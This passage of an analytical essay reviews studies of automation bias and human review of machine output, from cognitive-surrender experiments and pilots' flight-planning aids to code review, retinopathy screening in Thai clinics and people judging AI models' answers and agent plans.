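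Participants opened the chat on only about half the questions, and the figures of 92.7% and 79.8% cover only those. They followed wrong advice on about 42% of all the questions where it was available. The researchers did not record a first answer, so it is unknown how many people gave up a correct one. The wrong advice was also the mistake that the questions tempt people to make on their own, and people without the chat got 54.2% of the questions wrong. Much of the agreement with wrong advice must therefore come from people making the same mistake themselves.

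The comparison with the unaided group is more informative. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with two groups from the third experiment for later comparison:

| | Unaided | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Third experiment, no bonus or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Third experiment, bonus and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

In the first experiment, having a wrong AI available lowered accuracy by about 14 points. People opened the chat on 52.8% of questions. If the AI made no difference on the rest, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points on the questions where people opened the chat. That is a serious effect, but about a third of what the 80% figure suggests.

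Averaged over right and wrong advice, people with the chat got about 51% of the questions right, compared with 46% for people without it. The AI itself was right about half the time. Confidence rose more than accuracy, from 65% to 77%, and did not fall significantly among people who had received more wrong answers. They had no feedback to show them that half the answers were bad.

Shaw and Nave also classify the cases in which someone consulted the AI and it was wrong. Over all three experiments, they count 73.2% of these cases as cognitive surrender, because the person gave the AI's answer, and 19.7% as "offloading", in which the person overrode the AI and answered correctly. They infer how people thought from what they answered. Someone who worked on the bat-and-ball problem for two minutes, arrived at 10 cents and then saw the AI give the same answer would count as having surrendered.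 The experiments are good evidence that wrong advice lowers accuracy, but much weaker evidence that people stopped thinking.

### Why people follow wrong advice

People might follow wrong advice because they want to save effort, believe the machine is better than they are, shift their estimate towards a number they have seen, or miss the evidence against the advice. These causes can operate together, but they lead to different predictions.

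If people follow wrong advice to save effort, they should do so less often when a right answer is worth more to them. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them after every question whether they had been right. These participants overrode 42% of the wrong answers they consulted, compared with 20% in the group that received neither bonus nor feedback. So some people who follow wrong advice can reject it when they have a reason to try.

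However, the result does not isolate the effect of effort, because feedback can also teach people that the assistant makes mistakes. Separating effort from beliefs about the assistant would require one group with only the bonus and another with only feedback. As the table shows, the bonus and feedback also raised accuracy without the AI more than accuracy with a wrong AI, so the loss from having a wrong AI available was about 12 points without them and about 19 with them. The accuracy figures without the AI come from one question per person, so this increase may be chance, but there is no sign that the loss shrank. People may have overridden the AI more often mainly because they were solving more of the problems themselves.

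If people defer to save effort, time pressure should also make them defer more, but the results are mixed. The pathologists gave the AI more weight under the countdown. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, people with 30 seconds per question opened the chat about as often as people with unlimited time, and when they opened it, they followed its wrong answers about as often.

Some evidence also suggests that people follow wrong advice because they trust the machine. In the first experiment, people who scored one standard deviation higher on a scale of trust in AI had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer they had consulted. But they filled in the trust questionnaire after the task, so a pleasant experience with the assistant may have raised their trust.

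The flight experiment is harder to explain by belief in the monitor. Students who had the monitor estimated that about 82% of its instructions were right (the true figure was 94%), and they knew that the gauges were never wrong. They therefore obeyed a source they considered less reliable than the gauges. Students who agreed that the monitor let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and map made more commission errors (a correlation of 0.66), which fits better with their having left the checking to the monitor. But these answers also came after the task, so students who had checked less may simply have been describing what they did.

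Anchoring remains largely untested here. A pathology experiment could test it by showing specialists a percentage and telling them that a random number generator had produced it. Any shift in their estimates towards that number would be anchoring, because they would have no reason to use it.

Pilots may plausibly follow wrong advice because they miss the evidence against it, since the contrary reading is on another instrument and they have other things to do. This is a much less likely explanation for Shaw and Nave's results, because the question contains everything a person needs to reject the wrong answer. Asking people afterwards whether they looked at the evidence is unreliable. In a simulator study of pilots who flew aircraft with computerised displays, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that they tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there, so a pilot who shut down a healthy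 engine might sincerely report having seen other signs of fire.

Of these experiments, Skitka's written scenarios most directly separate missing the evidence from seeing it and discounting it. Participants see what the computer and the gauges indicate side by side, with the reliability of each as a percentage, and say what they would do. They don't have to look for the contrary reading or remember how reliable it is. If they still favour the computer when the gauges are more reliable, they are discounting evidence they have seen. If they favour the gauges, the commission errors in the simulator probably came from not checking, and a display that puts the gauge next to the instruction might prevent some of them.

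## What changes when people review a machine's work instead of doing it

Pilots and radiologists who get a machine's advice still make their own decisions. In much office work, the machine now produces the finished item, such as a letter, a program or a set of labels, and a person approves or corrects it. The invoice clerk, for example, used to type each record and now checks the ones the machine produces.

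A clerk who types an invoice has to read the total to enter it, but a clerk who reviews a machine's entry can approve the total without looking at it. Typing invoices also teaches a clerk what each supplier normally charges, and a reviewer who has never typed them has to learn this some other way or do without it.

The clerk also knows when she has finished typing, because every field is full. When she reviews 200 records, she doesn't know whether they contain ten errors or none, or what kind to look for, so finding two doesn't tell her whether to stop. A second reviewer can help with the number. If two clerks check the same batch independently and find a and b errors, of which m are the same, then the total number of errors is roughly

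N = a × b / m

If one clerk finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, with 6 in common, the estimated total is 20. Together they have found 16, so about 4 remain. The formula assumes that every error is equally easy to find. If neither clerk knows a certain tax rule, both will miss every error that depends on it, and the estimate will be too low.

### Answering alone and reviewing suggestions

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) comes close to comparing the two kinds of work directly. Shi, Christ and colleagues collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, many of the kind that arise in supervising AI, such as whether a model was lying in a conversation or whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Some people answered alone. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, each with a short justification. In a third arrangement, Google's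 Gemini split the question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. At least three people answered each question under each arrangement, and the most common answer counted as the group's.

People working alone were right on 62.5% of the questions, compared with 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5% with Gemini's help. Judged by these averages, the assistance hardly mattered. But Shi and colleagues also split the questions by whether the model, tested separately, had answered correctly. Where Sonnet was wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% without its suggestions to 20.6% with them. Where Sonnet was right, it rose by 7.3 points. For every 1,000 questions, the number of correct human answers works out like this:

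| | Sonnet right (653) | Sonnet wrong (347) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 498 | 127 | 625 |
| People with Sonnet's suggestions | 546 | 71 | 617 |

People gained 48 correct answers in one column and lost 56 in the other, so the total barely moved. In general, the change in average accuracy is

(share of questions the model gets right × gain there) − (share it gets wrong × loss there)

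which here is 0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1, or about −0.8 points. With a model that was right 90% of the time and the same gain and loss, the average would rise by about five points. A firm that tracked only average accuracy would then conclude that its reviewers had improved, although they had become much worse at correcting the model.

How much this matters depends on what the people are there to do. The Gemini arrangement produced slightly more right answers than people alone or Gemini alone, which was right on about 63% of the questions. That is an improvement if the firm only wants as many right answers as possible. But if people are there to catch the model's mistakes, only the questions it got wrong count, and on those Gemini's help reduced people's accuracy from 36.2% to 21.8%. On one set of detailed plans for AI agents, people working alone correctly judged 89.7% of the unsafe plans.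 This fell to 81.2% with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9% with Gemini's help, while accuracy on the safe plans rose.

The Gemini arrangement was supposed to leave the uncertain parts of a question to the person, but on a set of questions about cultural knowledge it had already filled in 96% of the smaller answers, so people were mostly reviewing. Offering several answers did not solve the problem either. When Sonnet's first choice was wrong but another candidate was right, people who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on a set of questions about lying and 16% on a set about which of two replies a user had preferred. They could not see which answer Sonnet had ranked first, so they weren't deferring to its ranking. The justification for the wrong answer may have been more convincing, or the question may have misled both the people and the model.

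Shi and colleagues describe these comparisons as observational. They ran the arrangements as separate studies, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random. Some groups were also small; only 11 people judged the agents' plans unaided. "Wrong" describes the model's answer in a separate test, which may not have been the suggestion people saw. On two sets of factual questions, the models could search the web in the test but not when assisting. The fall from 36.7% to 20.6% therefore does not measure how often people accepted bad suggestions. It also does not count negative consultations, because it compares different people's answers, with and without help.

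### The effort of objecting

Rejecting a machine's answer often takes extra work, such as writing a correction or an explanation, while approving it usually takes one click. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this difference affects what reviewers let through. In the study, 2,784 people recruited online checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a figure that supposedly came from an AI, and asked whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the AI's suggestions, and they scored each person on seven of them, four of which were wrong.

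The researchers randomly assigned half the participants to enter the right figure whenever they marked a suggestion wrong, while the other half only had to mark it. Those who had to enter a figure marked fewer suggestions wrong. They missed more errors, as the checking rule would predict when objecting takes more effort, but they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. These changes roughly cancelled out: accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it in a simple comparison, and the researchers' regressions showed no clear difference. Someone who marked every suggestion wrong would have scored 57%.

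The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of evidence on AI risks, accurately cites this experiment as showing that people are less likely to correct an AI's errors when correcting takes extra effort. It does not mention that false corrections also fell. Beck and colleagues explain the result as people saving effort, and reluctance to mark anything wrong would reduce both kinds of correction. Another, more favourable explanation is that someone who has to enter the right figure must first find it, and may discover that the AI's figure was right.

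When a tool is more accurate, reviewers have more correct suggestions to overrule by mistake and fewer errors to miss, so the requirement would probably raise accuracy. It could still be a bad rule where missing an error does far more harm than making a needless correction.

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with less favourable views were more accurate because they missed fewer errors, although they also rejected more correct suggestions. The link with accuracy remained after Beck and colleagues controlled for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. But distrust helps when more than half of the suggestions are wrong, as they were here. With a tool that is nearly always right, the same sceptics might do worse than the enthusiasts, just as the recruiters and luggage screeners did worse when they overruled good advice.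 The researchers also could not assign attitudes at random, so people who dislike AI may differ in some other way that makes them better at this task.

Participants who began with three correct suggestions later performed about as well as those who began with three wrong ones. Offering 75 pence to the most accurate tenth of participants also made little difference, but such a small and uncertain bonus is a weak test of whether money matters. Participants spent almost the same time on screens with wrong suggestions as on screens with correct ones (54 and 55 seconds), so the errors did not seem to make them pause. The experiment had no group that extracted the figures without suggestions, so it cannot show whether reviewing was less accurate than doing the work from scratch.

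People checking tables for a small fee may also behave differently from professionals checking work they are accountable for. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of experiments with AI systems that explain their output, supports this concern. In five of the studies that found automation bias, the participants were online workers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it. Of seven studies in which experts did something close to their real work, three found much weaker evidence of bias and four found none. The review suggests that many participants in earlier studies had no incentive to check properly. That is plausible, but the experts also knew more about the subject, and there are too few studies to separate the two explanations.

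### Errors in finished work

Reviewers can spot some errors only if they know how the work should have been done. Participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught 82% of errors such as a wrong digit, and about 77% of those in which the AI had taken a real number from the wrong row or column. They caught only 31% of errors that broke the rules for which emissions count, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Only 21% correctly judged one table where the AI's suggestion was right but recognizing this required knowledge of two ways of accounting for purchased electricity.

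Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, studied a harder kind of review. They observed 20 professionals at a large technology company: five data scientists, five designers, five product managers and five software engineers. Each spent 30 minutes with an AI agent building a model to predict which employees would leave the firm. They then spent another 30 minutes without AI on a related analysis of how employees used Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. They edited a plan and then criticised a notebook (a document that combines text, code and results). The researchers had planted eight defects in the two documents. The table shows how many of the 20 people raised each one:

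| Planted defect | In the plan | In the notebook | In either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out employees who did not use Copilot | 12 | 5 | 14 |
| Relies on a single measure of use | 9 | 8 | 12 |
| Breaks results down only by department | 10 | 9 | 12 |
| Treats an arbitrary correlation threshold as a conclusion | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Shows managers a bar chart of correlations | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Uses an axis that exaggerates tiny differences | not present | 3 | 3 |
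| Code does not do what the text claims | not present | 0 | 0 |
| Write-up never states that the correlations were near zero | not present | 0 | 0 |

On average, people caught 2.7 of the eight. Ma and colleagues point out that the first five are stated in the text, while a reader can find the last three only by comparing a claim with the code or the numbers. A reviewer who reads the notebook straight through as prose would notice nothing wrong with the last two.

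The contrast is partly because the first five defects appeared in both documents, which gave people two chances to catch them. In the notebook alone, which is a fairer comparison, people caught the first five 28 times out of a possible 100 and the last three 3 times out of 60. That gap is smaller than the one in the right-hand column, but it is still large.

A flaw may also be easier to see in a plan than in a finished product. In the first row, twelve people objected to leaving out the non-users when they read the plan, but the totals imply that nine of them did not object again when the same flaw appeared in the notebook. They may have been less critical of something that looked complete, but they may also have been short of time or seen no reason to repeat themselves.

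The study had only 20 participants, so its counts are imprecise. Even if the participants had been a random sample, 14 out of 20 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 46% to 88%, and none out of 20 with a rate as high as 17%. They all came from one company, and only one researcher decided which comments counted as catching a defect. Most were not data scientists, so some may have missed defects because they lacked the training rather than because they were reviewing the analysis instead of doing it. Nobody built the second analysis from scratch, so the study cannot show how many of the defects someone who had built it would have noticed.

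The first task is more informative about the knowledge people gain by doing the work. The data did not record who had left the firm, so participants had to construct a substitute. The agent tended to build it from the same measurements it then used to make predictions. The resulting model looked extremely accurate but gave no information about who would leave. Of the 15 participants who ended up with a trained model, 11 had this flaw in their notebooks, and none of the 11 noticed it.

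People who made more of the decisions themselves understood the result better (a correlation of 0.73) but completed less of it in the half hour (−0.59). Two designers finished every required part of the notebook but could not explain how their model worked. One data scientist could explain everything about his but had finished only an eighth of the required output. He said that going back over an analysis the AI had built was difficult, whereas "when you're doing it yourself from the get-go, it's much easier". These correlations do not prove that doing the work produced the understanding, because people with more expertise were also more likely to direct the agent closely. Expertise did not guarantee understanding, though, since three of the eight participants Ma and colleagues classed as experts scored zero on it.

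### What people say about checking

In a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*). About three quarters of those who answered a question on checking said they checked the output at least some of the time, for example by comparing it with other sources online. Their main concern seems to be accuracy. One respondent appreciated what AI could do but wrote that they "still feel the need to verify the results".

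"At least some of the time" covers both someone who checks every answer before acting on it and someone who looked up one surprising claim last month. The second person may still be checking sensibly if most of their questions are trivial. People who care about checking may also have been more willing to answer the question. Kelley and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which office workers said they checked AI output to ensure its quality, but that lack of time made it harder to think critically.

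Before the session, participants in Ma and colleagues' study described how much human involvement AI agents needed in their usual work. During the session, seven of the 12 participants with less expertise in data science were less involved than their descriptions implied, and none were more involved. The task was unfamiliar, so they may have described their usual work accurately. But people who sincerely report that they check a machine's work may be thinking of tasks they know well, and they are least able to judge work on unfamiliar ones.

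Some of the checks people use also fail to reveal errors. One designer asked the agent whether its prototype met all the requirements. Another participant had several agents criticise each other's work. Both ended up with complete notebooks, but neither caught the flaw in the model.

### Reviewing twice as much code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports on a firm that was trying to double its output, where AI writes much of the code and people mostly review it. Developers authored 2.09 times as many code changes as before. The merge rate (the share of proposed changes that go into the product) and the revert rate (the share that somebody later undoes) both stayed flat, although the findings above would suggest trouble at such a firm.

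The revert rate did not rise, which is evidence against the most pessimistic view, that reviewers were approving many changes that quickly broke the product. Developers would have had to undo many of those changes, which should have raised the rate. The firm may have had spare reviewing capacity, or the new changes may have been simpler to check.

The flat merge rate is weaker evidence because it depends on the same reviewers who may be paying less attention. If they spent the same total time on review as before, they had less than half as much time for each change. A hurried reviewer who approves nearly everything can produce the same merge rate as a careful reviewer who receives good code.

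Reverts come later and do not depend on the original reviewer alone, but several things must happen before one takes place. Somebody has to notice a fault, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change rather than repair it. Roughly,

revert rate = f × s × u

where f is the share of merged changes with a serious fault, s is the chance that someone finds the fault and traces it during the period of the study, and u is the chance that they respond by undoing the change. If f is 4%, s is 60% and u is 50%, the revert rate is 1.2%. If f rises to 6% while s falls to 40%, the revert rate is still 1.2%, although faults have become half as common again. This could happen if developers know the code less well because they did not write it, or if they have twice as many changes to search through. The revert rate alone cannot distinguish this from a firm where nothing has got worse.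 The formula also leaves out changes that developers undo for other reasons, such as a change of plan.

Developers rarely revert code that works correctly just because it is repetitive, badly organised or hard for the next person to change. Ma and colleagues cite research in which AI-assisted programming increased the burden of maintenance and review, especially for experts. The added burden would show up in how long later work takes, possibly after the study has ended.

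If the revert rate stays flat while the volume of changes doubles, the number of reverts doubles too. Suppose the firm used to merge 1,000 changes a month and revert 12. At 2.09 times the volume, it merges 2,090 and reverts about 25. Each change is as reliable as before by this measure, but customers may encounter twice as many faults. They may also get twice as many improvements, unless developers met the target partly by splitting their work into smaller changes. Smaller changes are easier to review and less likely to break anything, so splitting could raise the count and hold down the revert rate without anyone producing more or better software.

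## How users narrow their goals to fit what the machine can do

Splitting software changes into smaller ones alters what a firm counts. Users can also alter their own goals, often alone and a little at a time, because the machine falls short of what they first wanted.

The invoice clerk could narrow her goals to fit the software in four ways. She could drop a criterion the software ignores, such as whether the price matches the one agreed with the supplier. She could accept the first passable answer, such as the first supplier the software suggests when several have similar names. She could check only her own share of the work, the fields she typed, and leave the rest to the software. Or she could change her inputs by asking suppliers to use a layout the software reads well.

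Such changes do not always redefine the task. A supplier who adopts the new layout still gets the right payment for the same goods, so the clerk's goal is the same even though she has changed the invoices she works with. But if she puts handwritten invoices at the bottom of the pile because the software rejects them, she has narrowed the task to typed invoices, and suppliers who write by hand wait longer for their money. Firms can make the same changes deliberately when they redesign jobs, but often the person using the software makes them first.

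### Thirty pilots and a flight-planning aid

Storms often force a flight to change its route after take-off. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues tested a computer aid for planning these changes on 30 airline pilots. The aid showed current and forecast weather on a map of the United States and calculated the altitudes, fuel and arrival time for any route a pilot was considering. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions. All 30 thought aloud as they worked through the same four cases.

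With the sketching version, the pilot built a route by clicking on one waypoint after another. With the constraints version, he could also set a destination and the most turbulence and precipitation he would accept, and the computer found the shortest route within those limits. The automatic version also proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem, with both limits set to zero. Pilots with this version could still change the limits or sketch their own route.

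The computer's search treated the forecast as certain, so a route that passed just outside a predicted storm met the limits as well as one that stayed a hundred miles away.

Smith and colleagues chose their third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, because this omission led to a bad proposal. Thunderstorms lay scattered across the area, some of them too high to fly over. With both limits at zero, the computer proposed an eastern route that passed between two severe storms, which could easily grow and merge. If the pilot allowed light turbulence and light precipitation, it proposed a more sensible western route. A pilot who asked for the smoothest flight therefore got the riskier one. The table shows what the ten pilots in each group did:

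| | Sketching | Constraints | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Explored more than one general direction | 5 | 3 | 9 |

The abstract states that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan, but the counts were four pilots and one. If the designs made no difference, a gap at least this large between those two groups would occur by chance about 30% of the time. The count alone is weak evidence, and the case for an effect depends more on what the pilots said and did while planning.

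Pilots with the automatic version explored the most in this case, so a lack of effort does not explain their choices. Several of them also worked out the western route, but rejected it because the display predicted moderate turbulence at some altitudes over the last third of the flight. They went back to the computer's proposal, and did not examine the eastern route as critically. One of these pilots said afterwards that he would prefer the western route.

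Smith and colleagues therefore reject "overreliance" as an explanation. In their account, the pilots used a single criterion to eliminate the western route and then accepted the computer's proposal, the eastern route, by default. Because the computer had made its proposal early, the pilots would choose the western route only if they found no fault with it, and otherwise kept the eastern one when they stopped searching.

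The first case shows more clearly how the pilots came to drop a criterion. A line of storms blocked a flight east from Portland, and the computer's route went around the northern end. Of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes, six stayed farther from the storms than the computer's route did, and only two chose the computer's route. Most pilots with the other versions looked at that route on the national map and decided it was fine. Only one pilot in each of those groups explored more than one specific route, compared with six of those who sketched.

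To sketch a route, a pilot had to look closely at the waypoint where the plane could begin turning south. He could then see that the direct leg passed near the predicted storm, which led him to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. One pilot wondered aloud what they should do if the storm moved further north. When the computer drew the route, the pilots skipped the tedious work of sketching, during which they would have noticed the uncertainty.

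The narrower goal did no harm here, since Smith and colleagues considered the computer's route reasonable too. In the second case, pilots made better plans with the computer's help. Routes north and south of a storm were about the same length, but the southern one faced headwinds. Four of the ten sketching pilots went south, which took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Three pilots in that group had never looked at the wind display. Only one pilot with the constraints version went south, and none with the automatic version did. People can also overlook a criterion when planning without a computer's help. The one sketching pilot who chose the poor route to San Antonio picked each waypoint separately and never compared the eastern and western routes as wholes.

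*Weasel*, by Hayes, Larson and Ravinder, cites a 1997 article by Smith, McCoy and Layton for the finding that bad proposals seemed to do less damage when people explored the problem before seeing them. The 30-pilot experiment provides little support for this finding. Pilots with the constraints version saw no proposal until they asked for one, yet three of them took the poor route, almost as many as in the automatic group.

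Weasel, an aid for military planners, lists enemy moves that are consistent with the available intelligence and the planner's assumptions, but it does not look for moves that are unlikely and very dangerous. The planner still has to find those. If he treats the list as complete, he has narrowed his question from what the enemy might do to what the enemy would do if his assumptions were correct. But Hayes and colleagues observed that experts working without the aid also overlooked relevant moves, sometimes because they had fixed on an assumption and forgotten to question it. A systematic list could widen the search for these experts.

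### Three aircraft and a machine that handles pairs

Sometimes the machine divides the problem differently from the person. In *Respective Demands of Task and Function Allocation on Human-Machine Co-operation Design* (2002), Jean-Michel Hoc and Serge Debernard discuss a situation in which air traffic controllers see one conflict among three aircraft, while the machine can handle only pairs.

Suppose that aircraft must stay at least five miles apart. A is flying east and B is flying north at the same height and speed, and they will reach the same point at the same time. C is flying east alongside A, ten miles to the south. If nobody intervenes, C will stay ten miles from A and pass about seven miles from B, so only A and B are in conflict. A machine that handles pairs might turn A to the right so that it passes behind B, which solves that conflict but sends A towards C.

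The machine could then treat A and C as a new pair and turn one of them, perhaps creating another conflict. A controller who sees all three as one problem might turn A and C together by the same amount, so that both pass behind B and stay ten miles apart. This solution is hard to find by looking at pairs, because C was not initially in conflict with another aircraft.

SPECTRA, a tool tested in experiments with air traffic controllers, could take over some conflicts between two aircraft. If it took aircraft A and B and left C to the controller, she had to accept the tool's narrower version of the problem or reject the division. Some controllers rejected it, while others accepted it but felt less responsible for the tool's share. Performance still improved with the tool.

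The controllers who refused were defending the larger task. An observer could mistake their refusal for algorithm aversion when they in fact had a better description of the traffic. The controllers who felt less responsible had narrowed their own task, whatever the rules required. They did not necessarily miss conflicts as a result, since a controller might feel less responsible for an aircraft and still check it often enough.

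Problems can still arise where the two shares meet, even when average performance improves. Suppose ten conflicts arise in a busy period, and the machine takes four while the controller takes six. The solution to one conflict can interfere with another, and ten conflicts make 45 possible pairs. A controller who watches only her own six checks 15 of those pairs. If the machine treats each conflict separately, nobody checks the other 30. Most of those pairs will never cause a problem, so the arrangement can work well for a long time, especially if the machine gives the controller more time for her own share.

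Hoc and Debernard propose instead that the controller define the task and delegate a function. A task includes a goal and the aircraft involved, while a function is an operation, such as calculating a turn, that can serve many tasks. In the example, the controller would decide that A, B and C form one problem and that A should pass behind B. She would then have the machine calculate when and how much A should turn to do this without coming too close to C. The machine could still make a mistake, but she would know what its answer was for and would already have C in mind when she judged it.

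Defining the task takes time, however, and a controller needs the machine most when she has little time. She may also be unable to tell the machine everything she cares about. The constraints version of the flight-planning aid was close to what Hoc and Debernard recommend, since the pilot defined an acceptable route and delegated the search. But he could specify only the destination, the turbulence and the precipitation. He couldn't tell the computer that he distrusted the forecast, and three pilots in ten accepted the poor route. Delegating a function protects the user's goal only if he can instruct the machine about every part of the goal that matters, or remembers to check the missing parts himself.

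### Schedules that people can read

In factories, a common proposal is for a computer to build the production schedule and for a person to repair it when something changes, such as a machine breaking down. This reduces the scheduler's job from making a good plan to repairing the computer's plan. *The Role of Algorithm and Result Comprehensibility of Automated Scheduling on Complacency* (Cegarra and Hoc, 2008) examines how the computer's scheduling method affects the quality of these repairs.

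Understanding a computer's schedule is different from understanding the algorithm that produced it. A schedule is comprehensible if it follows the conventions schedulers expect when they read the display. For example, if schedulers normally leave a gap before a job only when the materials have yet to arrive, a gap in the computer's schedule should mean the same thing. Understanding the algorithm means being able to follow how the computer produced the schedule, which is difficult when the algorithm's complexity hides important constraints.

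Cegarra and Hoc found that a comprehensible result was necessary for good production and for limiting complacency. A comprehensible algorithm was associated with poor performance, because understanding it took the schedulers so much effort. This fits the checking rule. A scheduler can fairly easily compare a readable plan with what he knows about the factory, whereas tracing the computer's reasoning is hard and takes time away from repairing the plan. Similarly, seeing the total next to the part of the scan it came from would help the invoice clerk more than knowing how the software recognises a 3.

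But a result that is easy to read can still leave out important constraints. The computer's route around the storms near Portland was clear on the national map, and it looked acceptable partly because the map didn't show how far the storms might stray from the forecast. Likewise, a scheduler could accept a tidy plan that doesn't account for an unreliable supplier. The display has to clearly show the constraints that the machine left out, or at least give the person a reason to think of them.

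### New monitors in the operating room

When a machine fits the work badly, users may change the machine instead of their own way of working. *Adapting to new technology in the operating room* (Cook and Woods, 1996) reports observations of 22 procedures after a hospital introduced a computerised monitoring system for anaesthesia. The system's extra demands on staff tended to come at the busiest times. Staff responded by changing the equipment, which the paper calls *system tailoring*, or their own way of working, which it calls *task tailoring*.

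*Behind Human Error*, a 1994 report on accidents and the people blamed for them, describes a study of system tailoring in which staff set up a new device in advance so that they would hardly have to touch it during critical periods. This cancelled out many of the device's supposed advantages, since staff no longer used its flexible ways of arranging the data. Researchers also recorded which menu options physicians used during the first three months of heart operations with a new monitor, and found that many went unused. *Behind Human Error* treats it as typical for users to give up functions to get a device that is simple enough for the job.

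People have to tailor their tasks when the device is hard to change. If a computer opens a new window for every set of measurements, for example, someone has to clear the screen, a job that did not exist before. Staff may learn to do this during quiet periods, and devise reminders, so that they can see the patient's condition when an emergency begins. The report also describes people switching to simpler modes when they are busy, and tricking automated systems into silencing nuisance alarms.

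Neither kind of tailoring necessarily changes the goal. An anaesthetist who clears the screen early does extra work because of the machine, but she still follows the same measurements and wants the same result for the patient. Her task would narrow if she stopped consulting a useful measurement because it took too many steps to find. Silencing an alarm would also narrow it if she had no other way to detect the problem it signals.

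These observations describe skilled people coping with awkward equipment, and they do not measure how often the coping harmed patients or prevented harm. But they show why low use of a machine's functions can be misleading. A manager who looked only at the unused menus might conclude that the staff needed more training, when the staff may have found the safest way to use the device.

### Shorter sentences and clearer photographs

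Luger and Sellen (2016), in *Like Having a Really Bad PA*, interviewed 14 users of voice assistants such as Siri and found that the assistants fell well short of what users expected. People learned to speak in a few carefully pronounced keywords. Many used the assistant only for simple tasks, such as setting a timer, and did not trust it with anything complicated or important.

Users who give up on complicated requests narrow their goals, whereas a person who says "timer, ten minutes" is still asking for the timer they want. After a while the assistant may appear to work well because its users have stopped asking for the things it gets wrong. A company that measured only the share of requests completed would see an improvement even if the software had stayed the same. Suppose an assistant completes 95% of simple requests and 40% of difficult ones. If half of all requests are difficult, it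 completes 67.5% overall. If users learn to limit difficult requests to one in ten, the figure rises to 89.5%.

Fourteen interviews can show how people adapt but not how common each adaptation is. The pattern did persist for some years, however. *What Makes a Good Conversation?* (2019) still described speech with such agents as constrained and focused on tasks, while noting that more human-like conversation is not desirable for every interaction. Both studies predate assistants built on large language models, which can handle much longer and looser requests, so their findings about what voice assistants could do are out of date. Users' adaptations may last longer, since someone who learned to expect little in 2016 could go on asking for little after the software improved.

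When clinic staff narrow their goals to fit what a machine can do, the loss can fall on patients, whereas a user of a voice assistant mostly bears it herself. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) describes 11 clinics in Thailand that used an AI system from Google to screen for eye damage caused by diabetes. Nurses photographed patients' eyes for the system to assess. It needed very clear images, but only two of the clinics had a dedicated screening room that staff could darken properly. In the first six months, the system rejected 21% of about 1,800 images as too poor to assess.

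Nurses spent time retaking photographs, including some in which they themselves could see no sign of disease. Under the original procedure, a patient whose photograph the system rejected had to see a specialist, which could mean a long journey and a day off work. Nurses at some clinics feared this would cause needless hardship and discouraged patients from taking part in the study, so the system screened fewer of the people it was meant to serve.

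Rejected images can greatly reduce the share of disease that a screening programme finds. Suppose the system finds 90% of the disease in the images it accepts but rejects 21% of images, and disease is equally common in both groups. If none of the patients with rejected images sees a specialist, the programme finds only 71% of the disease. If half of them do, and the specialists also find 90%, the programme finds about 81%. The system's 90% rate is the same in both cases, so it doesn't measure how well the clinic is screening its patients.

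The researchers responded by having an eye specialist review each rejected image alongside the patient's records before deciding on a referral, so patients no longer had to travel just because a photograph was dark. This restored the original goal instead of requiring the nurses to adapt better to the machine.

In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (2022), Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues later studied the same kind of screening in 7,651 patients at nine clinics in Thailand. The system detected 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening disease, compared with 84.8% for retina specialists who reviewed the same patients' images, with about the same rate of false alarms. Almost a third of patients still needed a referral, for reasons that included unreadable photographs and poor eyesight as well as signs of the disease. The difficulties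 that Beede and colleagues observed suggest that the technology's success depended on the procedure around it as well as on the software, but given these later results, they don't prove that it couldn't work in Thai clinics.

### Error or skill

Whether a user's adaptation is an error depends partly on what the user knew when making it. In the pilots' fourth case, a storm near Dallas was drifting north, and a route on its northern side used about 2% less fuel than one on its southern side. Some pilots in every group chose the southern route for its larger margin of safety, and others chose the northern route to save fuel. Smith and colleagues had no objective way to decide who was right. A pilot who chose the northern route may have judged the uncertainty about the storm acceptable, or may never have considered it because a finished route was already on the screen. Only the pilot's account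 of his reasoning could reveal which had happened.

*Behind Human Error* warns that people's coping strategies can be "brittle", meaning that they work in routine situations but fail when several complications occur together. An anaesthetist who has arranged her monitor to suit an ordinary operation may be unable to find a rarely used measurement when she suddenly needs it. Until then, the designer would probably have heard nothing about the problem, because her skill in routine operations made the machine appear to work smoothly.

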